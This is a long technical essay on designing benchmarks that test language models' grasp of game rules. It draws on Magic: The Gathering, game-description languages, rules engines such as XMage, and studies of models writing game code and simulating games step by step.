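Churchill and colleagues conjecture that a program could always compute the result of a legal action. Proving this would probably require checking more than 20,000 cards. They had to exclude one case, in which both players name a number and the higher one wins. By convention, players may describe a number in any way they both accept. If the descriptions are complicated enough, there may be no way to compute which number is larger. Writing the numbers in binary solves this problem.

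*The Complexity of Deciding Legality of a Single Step of Magic* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2016) shows that checking whether a single action is legal is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class coNP. No fast method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* (Ward, Mills and colleagues, 2020) restates the result as "can be coNP", which is too loose to be informative because coNP also contains easy problems.

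The cause is rule 509.1c, which governs blocking. Some effects restrict blocks ("this creature can't block") and others require them ("this creature blocks if able"). In the 2015 rules that Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen used, the defending player's blocks must obey every restriction and, within those limits, satisfy as many requirements as possible. To confirm that a block is legal, a judge has to know that no other arrangement obeying the restrictions would satisfy more requirements.

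A small version of their proof shows why this is difficult. The defender has six creatures, A to F, which can each block one attacker. The defender must block the first attacker, Tromokratis, with all six creatures or not at all, and five spells each require A to block it. The other three attackers are copies of Guile, and the defender must block each copy with at least three creatures or not at all. Other spells require A, B and C to block the first Guile, C, D and E to block the second, and D, E and F to block the third.

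If all six creatures block Tromokratis, they satisfy five requirements. But A, B and C could block the first Guile while D, E and F block the third, which would satisfy six, so the block on Tromokratis is illegal. Suppose the third Guile's spells name B, E and F instead. No two Guiles now divide the six creatures between them, so five is the most any block can satisfy, and the same block on Tromokratis is legal. A judge can see this with six creatures, but with sixty there may be no quicker way than searching an enormous number of arrangements.

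Games rarely get into this state. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen found that the check becomes fast if the game contains none of the 63 cards that then created blocking requirements. It also becomes fast if the game contains none of a different group of 37 cards, most of which have or grant menace (blocking takes at least two creatures). They consider other kinds of action easy to check, because this only requires comparing pairs of objects and counting them. Churchill and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can check legality in general. The two papers can't both be right, because every problem in coNP can be solved by an algorithm, even if it is too slow to use.

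### What a test should exclude or cap

For a benchmark, the important distinction is between bounded and unbounded questions. A bounded question is about what is true after a stated number of actions, given the starting position and the players' choices. An unbounded question is about the eventual outcome, however long it takes. In Kuptsov and Khaziev's UNO game, for example, the ending is undecidable, but anyone can simulate the first thousand turns.

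No rules engine, however well programmed, can answer every unbounded question about Magic. This limit doesn't affect ordinary judge questions, which are bounded. It matters mostly for tests that a program generates in bulk, where nobody looks at each position.

| Question | Use in a test |
|---|---|
| What does this spell do here? | Keep, with all choices stated |
| Can this spell target that creature? | Keep |
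| Is this block legal? | Cap the number of creatures and blocking requirements |
| What is the position after n actions? | Cap n and the size of any numbers |
| Can a player win within n actions? | Cap n and the options at each choice |
| Does this sequence ever end? | Keep only with a proof of the answer |
| Who eventually wins from this position? | Exclude unless someone has proved the answer |
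| Does this strategy always win? | Exclude unless someone has proved the answer |

The cap should count actions rather than turns, because the Riftbound machine does its whole computation in one turn. It should also be fairly low. Howe and Churchill report that an optimised program for calculating 1+1 on the original Magic machine took 3,958,876,878 rounds of both players' turns. A question about that program's result is bounded and has a definite answer, but the computation is far too long for a test item.

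A low cap also keeps the test more focused on rule comprehension. A model that misjudges a block with sixty creatures may interpret rule 509.1c correctly but be unable to search all the arrangements, as a human judge would be. Two or three well-chosen requirements are enough to test whether the model applies the rule that the defender must satisfy as many requirements as possible.

Loops need care because they come up in real games and judges have to rule on them. If a sequence of forced actions returns to exactly the same position, it will repeat forever, and the answer key can record that. If the position keeps changing, calling the sequence endless requires a proof. Stopping an engine after a million actions doesn't provide one, so a generator should discard the item rather than record a draw.

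## Turning written rules into programs that give the answers

A program that works out the result of any legal action could answer thousands of bounded questions, which would satisfy the second premise. To create one, someone can write the rules in a logic language, build a rules engine by hand, or have a language model write the code from the rules text. Once the program exists, each answer takes almost no effort. The harder part is making sure that the program matches the rulebook exactly.

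### Rules as logical statements

The Game Description Language (GDL) appeared in 2005, alongside a yearly competition for programs that had to play unfamiliar games from the rules alone. GDL describes a game as a list of logical statements that use a small set of keywords. These are the main keywords, with examples from tic-tac-toe.

| Keyword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `init` | Holds at the start | `init(control(x))`: x has the first turn |
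| `true` | Holds in the current position | `true(control(x))`: it is x's turn |
| `legal` | A player may make this move | `legal(x, mark(1,1))`: x may mark a corner |
| `does` | A player makes this move | `does(x, mark(1,1))`: x marks the corner |
| `next` | Holds in the next position | `next(control(o))`: o has the next turn |
| `terminal` | The game is over | `terminal` |
| `goal` | A player's score | `goal(x, 100)`: x has won |

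*Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) gives half of the game's turn-taking as `next(control(o)) :- true(control(x))`. The sign `:-` means "if", so the rule means that o has the turn in the next position if x has it in the current one.

To apply a move, a program takes the facts about the current position, adds the players' moves, and works out every `next` statement that follows. Those statements become the new position. Nothing carries over by default, so a mark on the board disappears after one turn unless another rule keeps it there. These steps are routine for an ordinary program, though not necessarily for a language model.

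Parts of Magic would fit this style quite well. The limit on playing lands might look like this:

```
legal(P, play_land(C)) :- true(main_phase(P)), true(in_hand(P, C)),
                          land(C), not true(played_land(P))
```

In words, player P may play card C if it is P's main phase, C is in P's hand, C is a land, and P has not yet played a land this turn. (The real rule has a few more conditions.) But the enchantment Exploration allows a second land. The description must then count the lands played and compare that count with the number allowed, and because GDL has no built-in arithmetic, the writer has to define the numbers too. Many other Magic cards also alter general rules. The writer would have to foresee all of them or rewrite the description whenever a card set introduced a new kind of exception.

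GDL worked poorly even for games much smaller than Magic. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs had to do a lot of slow logical deduction, and that complex rules led to descriptions so long that large games were unplayable. The original language also excludes chance and hidden information, so a shuffled deck needs an extension called GDL-II, which performs even worse. GDL can describe only finite games, so it can't represent the Turing machine built from Magic cards, whose tape can grow without limit.

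Newer languages are easier to use. Ludii, designed for traditional games, has a few thousand keywords for common game concepts, which keep descriptions short. Miernik and colleagues' system describes a game as a network of points joined by arrows and translates it into C++ code that typically runs 10 to 20 times as fast as Ludii. That solves much of the speed problem, but someone would still have to write down what every Magic card does.

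### Valid descriptions of the wrong game

When a game's rules are written in logic, a program can prove things about them before anybody plays the game. GDL's users call a game "well-formed" if every player always has a legal move until the game ends, the game always ends, and each player wins in at least one possible sequence of moves. Many games meet these requirements, so a well-formed description may still describe the wrong game.

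He and colleagues broke a description of tic-tac-toe by deleting the rule that returns the turn to x. After one move each, neither player could do anything and the game never ended. They then had a solver look for the smallest edit that would make the game well-formed and finish it within nine moves. After about 35 seconds, the solver added `next(control(x))` with no condition attached. This gives x the turn in every later position, including those where o also has it. The repaired description passed every check, but it described a different game, in which both players mark squares at the same time from the second move onwards.

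They next required that x not keep the turn permanently. The solver then found the missing rule, but it also found an equally small alternative in which x gets the next turn unless x has just marked one particular corner. Once they also required that exactly one player have the turn in each position, all the smallest repairs produced the ordinary game.

This worked because He and colleagues already knew how tic-tac-toe should work and could state what was missing. For Magic, someone would have to write such requirements for combat, the layers and thousands of cards. A complete list would be a second formalisation of the rules, with its own mistakes. The search may also not scale to Magic, since He and colleagues prove that finding a smallest repair is very hard in general.

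### XMage

XMage is an open-source program, maintained by volunteers, for playing Magic online. It enforces the rules for more than 28,000 cards, using shared code for things such as turns, combat and layers, and separate code for each card. A tester could put Urborg, Blood Moon and an Island on its battlefield, look up which colours of mana the Island can make, and record the answer. Swapping in other lands would give more questions with almost no extra work. The benchmark mage-bench already uses XMage to run games between language models.

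*Deceptive Game Design?* (2025) puts the number of unique cards Magic released in its first 32 years at about 30,000. XMage therefore covers most of the game, although the two counts come from different times and may define a card differently. The missing cards do fairly little harm, since the engine can't give an answer about them. Bugs are worse because the engine gives a wrong answer without marking it as wrong. The 28,000 cards in XMage make about 392 million pairs, and the volunteers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Players will probably notice a bug that affects a popular deck, but one involving two cards that hardly anyone plays together could stay for years.

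Dependency, the exception that decided the Blood Moon case, shows how such a bug could arise. An engine could test for it literally by applying the two effects in both orders on copies of the game and comparing the results. This is slow, because the engine would have to test many pairs of effects and repeat the tests whenever the position changed. A programmer might instead label the cards, marking Blood Moon as an effect that sets land types and Urborg as one that depends on such effects. This is fast and gives the right answer for these two cards. But if the programmer of a new card like Urborg forgot the label, the engine would use timestamps instead. It would be right whenever Blood Moon arrived first and wrong whenever the new card did, and a quick check might miss the bug by trying only the first order.

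An engine encodes only its programmers' interpretation of the same rules and Oracle text that judges read. XMage has no authority over Magic's rules, so if its behaviour conflicts with rule 613.8, XMage is wrong.

Engines also go out of date when the rules change. When Wizards abolished damage assignment order in 2024, the maintainers of every Magic engine had to change its combat code. The later exemption for Sagas without chapters required another change. The rewording of more than 13,000 cards in early 2025 should have had little effect on an engine whose programmers write each card's behaviour by hand, but it could have caused a lot of trouble for one that generates the behaviour automatically from the Oracle text.

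XMage is also slow by machine learning standards. *UrzaGPT* (2025), which trained language models to choose cards for a deck, had to compare the models' choices with human ones because no fast simulator of the full game existed. Speed matters less for a question set, since most questions involve only a few actions.

Researchers who need speed often simplify the rules, which can slightly change the game. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026), which presents a Magic benchmark, summarises the mulligan (the option to replace a poor opening hand) as drawing one fewer card each time, up to three times. Under the official rules, a player draws seven cards every time and then puts back one for each mulligan. Keeping the best six of seven cards is better than drawing six. The summary may be loose wording, but a program that followed it would give wrong answers about opening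 hands.

### Programs written by language models

Building an engine by hand takes years, so it would help if a model could write one from the rulebook. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) gave three models the rules of twelve board games and asked for playable Python programs. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Half the games were well known, such as chess and checkers, and half were obscure. The researchers renamed the games and pieces to discourage the models from reproducing code they had seen in training. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with A and V in place of X and O.

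Each model programmed each game in three ways: freely, within a standard framework the researchers supplied, and by adapting its free version to that framework. The researchers then tested all 108 programs by hand. They found no errors in 42 and could not play 26 at all. Claude did best, with 20 of its 36 programs free of errors and none unplayable. GPT-4o wrote 12 error-free programs and DeepSeek wrote 10. The researchers played only one or a few rounds of each game, so they may have missed rarer errors.

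The framework usually made the task harder. Claude got nine of the twelve games right when it could organise the code as it liked, but only five when it had to fit the framework from the start. A model adding new cards to an existing Magic engine would face the same difficulty, since the code for each card has to fit the engine's conventions.

Many of the faulty programs ran without crashing. In checkers, a player who can capture a piece must do so. Most versions left this out, although it was in the rules the models received. In Nine Men's Morris, players begin by placing pieces on an empty board, and only later can a player lose by running out of pieces. Several programs applied this losing condition from the start, so the game ended after one move because the opponent had no pieces yet. None of the models produced a fully correct version of the game.

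A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, won't catch mistakes like these. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes C++ engines from rule texts and gets up to 100 attempts to fix the errors that the compiler reports. This works well for misspelt names and wrong data types, but a checkers engine that omits the forced-capture rule still compiles without errors.

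Newer models almost always produce code that runs, but they still fail to implement parts of a long specification. In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had models write video games from 100 design documents averaging about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), much shorter than the Comprehensive Rules. With Claude Fable 5.1, 98.7% of the games passed the checks for compiling and running, but the overall score for fidelity to the documents was only 77.0. One game required players at their card limit to remove a card before gaining another. An AI grader that read the code gave full marks for this rule, but in the running game a player could take the new card and keep all the old ones.

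Rules that rely on other rules did worst. In 100 games by GPT-5.6 Sol, the graders judged 72.4% of these rules correct on their own, but only 22.7% when every rule they relied on also had to be correct. This drop isn't surprising, because if each rule had an independent 72.4% chance of being right, a rule that relied on four others would have only a 20% chance of working. The graders were also models, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the Blood Moon answer relies on rules for land types, layers, timestamps and dependency, and a fault in any of them can make it wrong.

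### Recorded games as tests

A programmer can find many such errors by comparing the new program with records of games played under the correct rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this check. They gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches between players who moved at random. Each record contained the positions, legal moves, moves played and scores.

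Every step of a record becomes a set of small tests. Suppose a record of a Connect Four game, in which players drop discs into seven columns, shows column 3 full and the other six open. One test gives the generated program this position and checks that it lists the same six legal moves. Another makes the recorded move and checks that the disc lands where it did in the record. If a test fails, the system returns the error to Gemini, which revises the program. This repeats until every test passes or Gemini has used its 500 calls.

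The researchers tried the method on ten games, including four they invented so that no program for them could be in the training data. They then tested the finished programs on 10,000 steps from 100 other games. The table shows average results for five of the ten.

| Game | Accuracy on sample records | Accuracy on new games | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised chess (invented) | 100% | 100% | 5 |
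| Backgammon | 100% | 99.9% | 17 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of War (invented) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% | 500 |

Of these games, gin rummy has the rules closest to a dense rulebook, though they are still far shorter than Magic's. A hand ends with several stages of scoring, in which players lay out sets of cards, add cards to the opponent's sets, count what is left over and check for a special penalty. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that this procedure caused the errors. (Elsewhere they give somewhat higher accuracies, 84% on the samples and 79% on new games.) When a player using the generated program faced one using the real rules, it forfeited 94% of its games by attempting an illegal move or crashing.

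Even 98% accuracy can be too low for an answer key. If the errors in Hand of War were random, the program would have less than an even chance of completing 40 steps without an error. But errors probably cluster around a few rules. The program would then answer most short questions correctly but get questions about a neglected rule wrong nearly every time, and those are the questions that a tester of rule comprehension most wants to ask.

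The method also depends on where the records come from. Lehrach and colleagues took theirs from existing correct programs, but Magic has none, and a program built from XMage's records would reproduce XMage's bugs. Random play is another problem because five random games of Magic would almost never bring Urborg and Blood Moon together, so a program could pass every test without handling dependency. In card games, the records need to include the hidden cards. The programs became less accurate when the researchers gave the model only what one player could see.

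In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) have a strong model read the rules and write about five short test scenarios for each game, such as a win, a draw at the turn limit and an illegal move that the program should refuse. This doesn't require an existing program, so it works for games that nobody has programmed before. But if the model misreads a rule when writing a scenario, the test will reward programs with the same mistake. For Magic, the judge quizzes already provide scenarios of this kind, with answers by people who know the rules well.

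### Comparing independent readings

Chess programmers have an unusually good check called perft. The program counts every sequence of legal moves up to a given length, and the programmer compares the totals with published ones. From the opening position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four. A program that omits a rule will eventually produce a different total. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that AI agents writing chess engines added perft checks without being asked. Magic has no such totals, because the legal moves depend on the players' decks and on thousands of cards, but testers can still compare two engines.

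*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns written rules into programs for new two-player games that a model invents. One model programs each game from its written rules, then a model from a different family programs it again from the same rules without seeing the first version. Both programs replay the same 60 random matches, and the researchers reject the game if any result differs.

To test what these checks catch, Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in three games that they knew to be correct. In one kind of fault, the program declared the loser to be the winner. It still accepted only legal moves, always finished, and gave the players opposite scores, so it passed all the mechanical tests. Only the comparison with the second program exposed the fault. When they ran the comparison on 42 newly invented games, it rejected one, in which one program had 30 possible actions and the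 other had 31. The written rules for that game turned out to be ambiguous, so the fault was in the rulebook rather than the code.

Two programs can also share a misreading. Li and colleagues compared ten accepted games with their rules line by line and found that eight matched exactly. One of the other two ended the game when a player had no legal move, a case the rules left open. The other rounded scores to whole numbers although its rules gave an unrounded formula, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. At that rate, even comparing it with a program that didn't round would have had less than a 4% chance of revealing the difference in 60 replays. Rare interactions in Magic would be missed in the same way, so testers should choose the positions to compare rather than rely on random ones.

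XMage isn't the only open-source Magic engine (Forge is another), and RulesGuru and the judge quizzes provide thousands of questions to run through both. A disagreement would show that something was wrong but not where. Some of the errors in earlier sections could have appeared as disagreements like these:

| Situation | Engine | Answer key | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urza's Saga under Blood Moon | Goes to the graveyard | Stays as a Mountain | Engine uses the rules from before the 2025 change |
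| First of two blockers gains toughness after blocking | Attacker can still kill the other | Both survive | Key uses the combat rules from before late 2024 |
| Cost of Realmbreaker's ability | One mana | Ten mana | Engine imported damaged data from Gatherer |
| Saddling a Mount with two small creatures | Allowed | Not allowed | Key follows a rule that lacked the word "total" |

As with any disputed answer key, a person has to decide each case from the rules.

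### Cost and coverage

A small game such as tic-tac-toe needs to be turned into a program only once, because its rules don't change. Lehrach and colleagues' system produced a correct program for tic-tac-toe after two calls to the model. For Magic, somebody has to keep adding new cards and checking old code several times a year. A tester can reduce this work by using only one edition of the rules and a few hundred cards. The questions would gradually become out of date, but their answers would stay correct for the stated edition.

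Another option is to start with the program and produce the rulebook from it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to create new card and betting games, each with a rulebook of roughly 8,600 to 39,000 characters. In one game, a hand scores the sum of its cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. The program defines the correct answer, so any mismatch is an error in the rulebook. New games take little effort to create, and no model can have seen their rulings. But they lack the exceptions that Magic has accumulated over thirty years, and they have no judges who can independently confirm an answer.

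Li and colleagues can discard any game on which two programs disagree with little loss, because a model can easily invent another. A Magic test that did the same would lose some of its best questions, since engines are most likely to disagree about rare interactions. Those questions should go to a judge instead. The judge should also check a sample of the questions on which the engines agree, because both engines could be based on the same misreading of a rule, and the wrong answer would otherwise end up in the answer key.

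## Applying formally written rules step by step

When a program can supply the answers, a tester can check whether a language model reaches the same answers from the same rules. GDL makes this test unusually clean because the model can read exactly what the program reads. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the GDL descriptions of 35 games, asked them to simulate the games, and checked their answers with a real simulator.

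### Four tasks and two measures

In the first task, the model receives the rules, the current position and the players' moves, and lists every fact that holds in the next position. In the second, it lists every legal move in a given position. In the third, it works out the opening position from the rules, applies a sequence of moves (five in the main experiment) and gives only the final position. The fourth is the same except that the model chooses the moves, which must be legal but don't have to be good.

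The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The prompts asked for only the answer. The first three models can reason privately before answering but Llama 3.3 can't, which probably explains part of its low scores.

The researchers chose the 35 games from a pool of 86 after a preliminary trial, favouring games with large positions, games that had been especially easy or hard for the models, and games on which the models' results had differed widely. Five of the 35 are versions of checkers. The averages therefore describe this selection better than they describe GDL games in general.

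The first measure, Jaccard overlap, compares the model's list of facts with the correct list. It is the number of facts that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, averaged over all the test cases. The second, the exact-match rate, is the percentage of answers with an overlap of exactly 1. Suppose the correct position has 20 facts and the model gets 19 right but replaces the last with a false one. The lists share 19 facts and together contain 21 distinct facts, so the overlap is 19/21, or about 0.90, but the answer does not count as an exact match.

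Overlap also gives credit for facts that the move didn't change. If a chess position were described with one fact for each square and one for whose turn it is, an ordinary move would change three of the 65 facts. A model that ignored the move and copied the old position would still score 62/68, about 0.91. Llama 3.3's overlap of 0.973 on chess is therefore less impressive, and only 15% of its chess positions were completely right.

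| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 0.995, 95.6% | 0.977, 83.6% | 0.975, 80.6% | 0.823, 31.3% |
| Legal moves | 0.963, 83.9% | 0.886, 69.1% | 0.865, 71.1% | 0.486, 14.1% |
| Position after five given moves | 0.865, 73.4% | 0.843, 59.1% | 0.688, 38.9% | 0.493, 13.3% |
| Position after five moves of its own | 0.808, 65.3% | 0.616, 46.9% | 0.561, 34.7% | 0.175, 9.6% |

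(Each cell gives the average overlap and then the exact-match rate.)

Listing all the legal moves is harder than applying one, because the model has to consider every candidate and a single omission makes the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.9%, with perfect scores on 23 of the 35 games and scores below 50% on six, including 15% on chess. A chess player may not leave their own king under attack, so the model has to check each candidate move separately.

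### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p* to the power *t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that is right 95.6% of the time has an even chance of completing about 15 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, the number rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

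If Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.6% accuracy applied independently to each move, about 64% of positions would be right after ten moves. Świechowski and colleagues measured sequences of several lengths.

| Moves | Predicted from 95.6% per step | Measured exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 87% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 73% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 64% | 70.3% |

The model starts well below the prediction and ends above it. It falls short early largely because it has to work out the opening position. In two small versions of checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was always correct when the researchers supplied the current position, but without it, the model was never correct one move into the game.

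The slow decline afterwards has at least two likely causes. One is that errors cluster in certain games. If a model were perfect on half the games and 91.2% reliable per step on the others, its average would be 95.6%, but it would get about 70% of ten-move sequences right, compared with 64% if it were 95.6% reliable on every game. The other is that some games don't require a model to work out each position from the previous one. In tic-tac-toe, marks stay where players put them, so a model can copy the list of moves straight onto the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% after ten moves on a large version of that game.

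Some of the multi-step failures weren't failures of reasoning at all. On a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5% after two moves, 30% after five and 90% after ten. The researchers suggest at one point that complicated interactions in the game amplified early errors. But the overlap equals the exact-match rate at each of these lengths, so every answer was either perfect or worth nothing. That pattern fits their other observation much better, which is that the model often got all the facts of this game right and put the brackets in the wrong place. (The simulator gives an unreadable answer zero on both measures.)

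Newer models still lose accuracy over long sequences. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules in text and a list of events, such as moving objects until they hit an obstacle or reflecting part of the grid. The models had to return the entire final grid without using tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was exactly right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. The formula would predict about 4% after 64, so here too errors accumulated more slowly than they would if they were independent. The exact-match rate doesn't measure how many cells are wrong. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, had similar rates after eight events, but on the cases that both got wrong, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax 67.

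The kind of step matters as much as the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to add up the values of a long list of those words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) estimates Claude 3.7's reliability per step at 98.7% on one kind of tracking task and 92.9% on a grid task. Its overall scores on the two tasks were 71.2% and 18.2%. The length of a benchmark's questions alone is therefore a poor measure of their difficulty.

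Errors can also lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a conversation's history, models that answered without reasoning first became more likely to make further mistakes, but versions of Qwen3 that reasoned first did not. A tester can measure how much of a failure comes from this build-up by supplying the correct history before every step. In a Magic test, this would mean restating the full game state after each action. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted moves well when given the correct history in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which suggests that part of their difficulty lay in continuing to apply a rule over many steps.

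### Changing the names

A model might rely more on what it learned about rooks from chess books than on the rule it is given. Świechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the five-move task with new names for everything except GDL's own keywords. For example, `cell` became the placeholder `term12` in one version, the unrelated dictionary words `openvessel` in another, and the random string `AoinIj6` in the third. The logic stayed the same, so the changes would not affect a simulator. The table gives the exact-match rates.

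| Names | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

The researchers call the loss mild, which is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the difference was not statistically significant, but not for GPT-OSS, which lost nearly four fifths of its correct answers even in the renamed version where it did best. The overlap scores make the effect look smaller than it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap rose from 0.865 to 0.898 with random strings, apparently because fewer of its answers scored zero while more contained a small error.

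Unrelated words lowered scores more than random strings did for all three of the stronger models. Unlike a random string, a word has a meaning that can conflict with its role in the game. The researchers also suggest that placeholders are harder than random strings because `term12` and `term13` are easy to mix up, but the difference between placeholders and random strings was not significant for any model. Familiar names helped more as the sequences of moves grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten.

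Research on planning has found similar results for newer models. A planning problem lists the available actions, with their conditions and effects, and asks for a sequence that reaches a goal, so a valid plan has to obey the rules at every step. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced all the names in 360 such problems with random strings. The number solved fell from 161 to 142 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the names replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro still nearly matched the best conventional planning program, which doesn't depend on names and solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans were more than 200 steps long.

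However, models still depend on the names used in a problem. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms of a block-stacking problem, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% with all of them changed. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a model to choose the most harmful names it could find, which cut planning success by more than 70%.

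Testers who rename Magic cards should choose neutral names. If Blood Moon becomes "Forest Blessing", a wrong answer might only show that the name confused the model. Renaming also doesn't rule out memory, because the structure of the rules stays the same. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised familiar puzzles even when random strings replaced the names. But it lost few solutions on the puzzles it didn't recognise, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

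### What the models got wrong

Świechowski and colleagues analyzed the mistakes of the two Gemini models, and the most interesting ones involved missing rules. In a trading game called farmers, a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any goods of another kind, because the game's description omits the rules that would carry them over. The models kept the goods anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention the missing rules while simulating the game, but it identified them when the researchers asked directly whether the description contained mistakes.

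The small checkers games produced a related error. Their descriptions list both black and white squares at the start, but the rules preserve only the black ones. The white squares therefore vanish after the first move, yet the models often kept them. In both games, the models behaved as if things stay the same unless something changes them, which is a sensible assumption in most settings but not in GDL.

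It is debatable how much this should count against a model. The simulator follows the literal text, so filling the gap in the rules of farmers is an error. But when Magic's rule for saddling a Mount lacked the word "total", the accepted answer followed what Wizards had meant, so a model that filled the gap would have been marked correct. Testers who want rules applied literally need to say so in the prompt, because otherwise the score doesn't separate misunderstanding a rule from repairing it.

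The models also made less excusable mistakes, such as sometimes proposing diagonal moves in battlebrushes, where pieces may move only up, down, left or right. The rule for legal moves requires the squares to be `adjacent`, and separate rules define that word, so the models may not have followed the reference. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports the same kind of failure with invented rules. A big fox starts with seven "ashen frosts". Standing in a celestial garden makes it starve, starving makes it lose three "forbidden voids", and it loses two frosts for each lost void, which leaves one frost. The model applied only the first rule and answered seven.

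Long chains like this seem to be a general weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to score lower on games where rules depended on many layers of other rules (a correlation of −0.53), while Flash's scores were more closely related to the total number of rules (−0.60). The researchers compared 40 features across only 35 games, some of them similar, so these correlations are weak evidence about the cause.

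### What a formal description leaves out

A GDL test satisfies the first two premises almost completely, since each question has one answer and a program can find it with little computation. This is possible because a person settles the ambiguities before the model sees the rules. *CoToan* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how small these decisions can be. In Vietnamese Mathematical Chess, a piece captures another when a sum, product or similar calculation gives the right distance, and sometimes two calculations justify the same capture. Nguyen had to decide whether that counts as one move or two. In one position, the choice determines whether there are 43 legal moves or 44, and a model listing them from an English rulebook would have to make the decision itself.

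Exceptions are also easier to apply in GDL, because the writer has already built them into the rules they affect, while the reader of a Magic card has to notice the conflict. The chess description is also far shorter than Magic's Comprehensive Rules. It uses 102 rules to determine the next position, and they refer to each other by exact names that a model can search for. The Comprehensive Rules are written in prose, and nothing on the card Blood Moon directs the reader to rule 305.7. The 35 games also have no shuffled decks or secret hands.

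A GDL version of the Blood Moon question would therefore be much easier than the original. Whoever wrote it would already have worked out how the two cards interact, so the model would only have to follow the resulting conditions to the Island. The players who got the question wrong made their mistakes earlier, while working out what the English sentences meant and which other rules applied.

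## Finding and applying the right rule in written questions

Written questions can test whether a model chooses the right rules and applies them correctly, if the model receives the rules in ordinary prose and has to decide which ones are relevant. The best-developed tests of this kind use basketball contracts and tax forms rather than Magic.

### Missing a rule and misapplying it

*Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RuleBench, a benchmark built from "if … then" rules. One of the paper's simplest examples is "if A likes B, then B likes A." Someone who knows that Mike likes Jane has to match Mike to A and Jane to B before concluding that Jane likes Mike. The benchmark's own rules are longer and cover subjects such as family relationships, criminal charges and harmful content.

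To find out where models went wrong, the researchers gave them the right rule along with two that didn't apply, and told them to choose one and reason with it. They counted choosing the wrong rule as a "triggering error", and choosing the right rule but drawing the wrong conclusion as an "execution error". Models tended to make triggering errors when a rule had a long condition, such as a chain of family relationships, and execution errors when the condition was easy to recognise. But the researchers had replaced the rules' true conclusions with false ones for this analysis, so some execution errors may have come from models relying on what they had learned in training instead of the rule.

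Irrelevant rules lowered scores considerably. On the family questions with true conclusions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 82.7% correctly when given only the rule it needed, and 63.5% when also given two irrelevant ones. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the comparison is worth repeating with newer models.

RuleBench is seriously limited as a template for a rulebook test because each of its questions depends on exactly one rule. The Blood Moon question depends on several rules from two chapters. A model that finds all but one of them has done better than a model that finds none, but a single label can't record the difference.

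### Four measures of rule use

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 95 rules and 816 problems in three fields. The problems require several rules at once.

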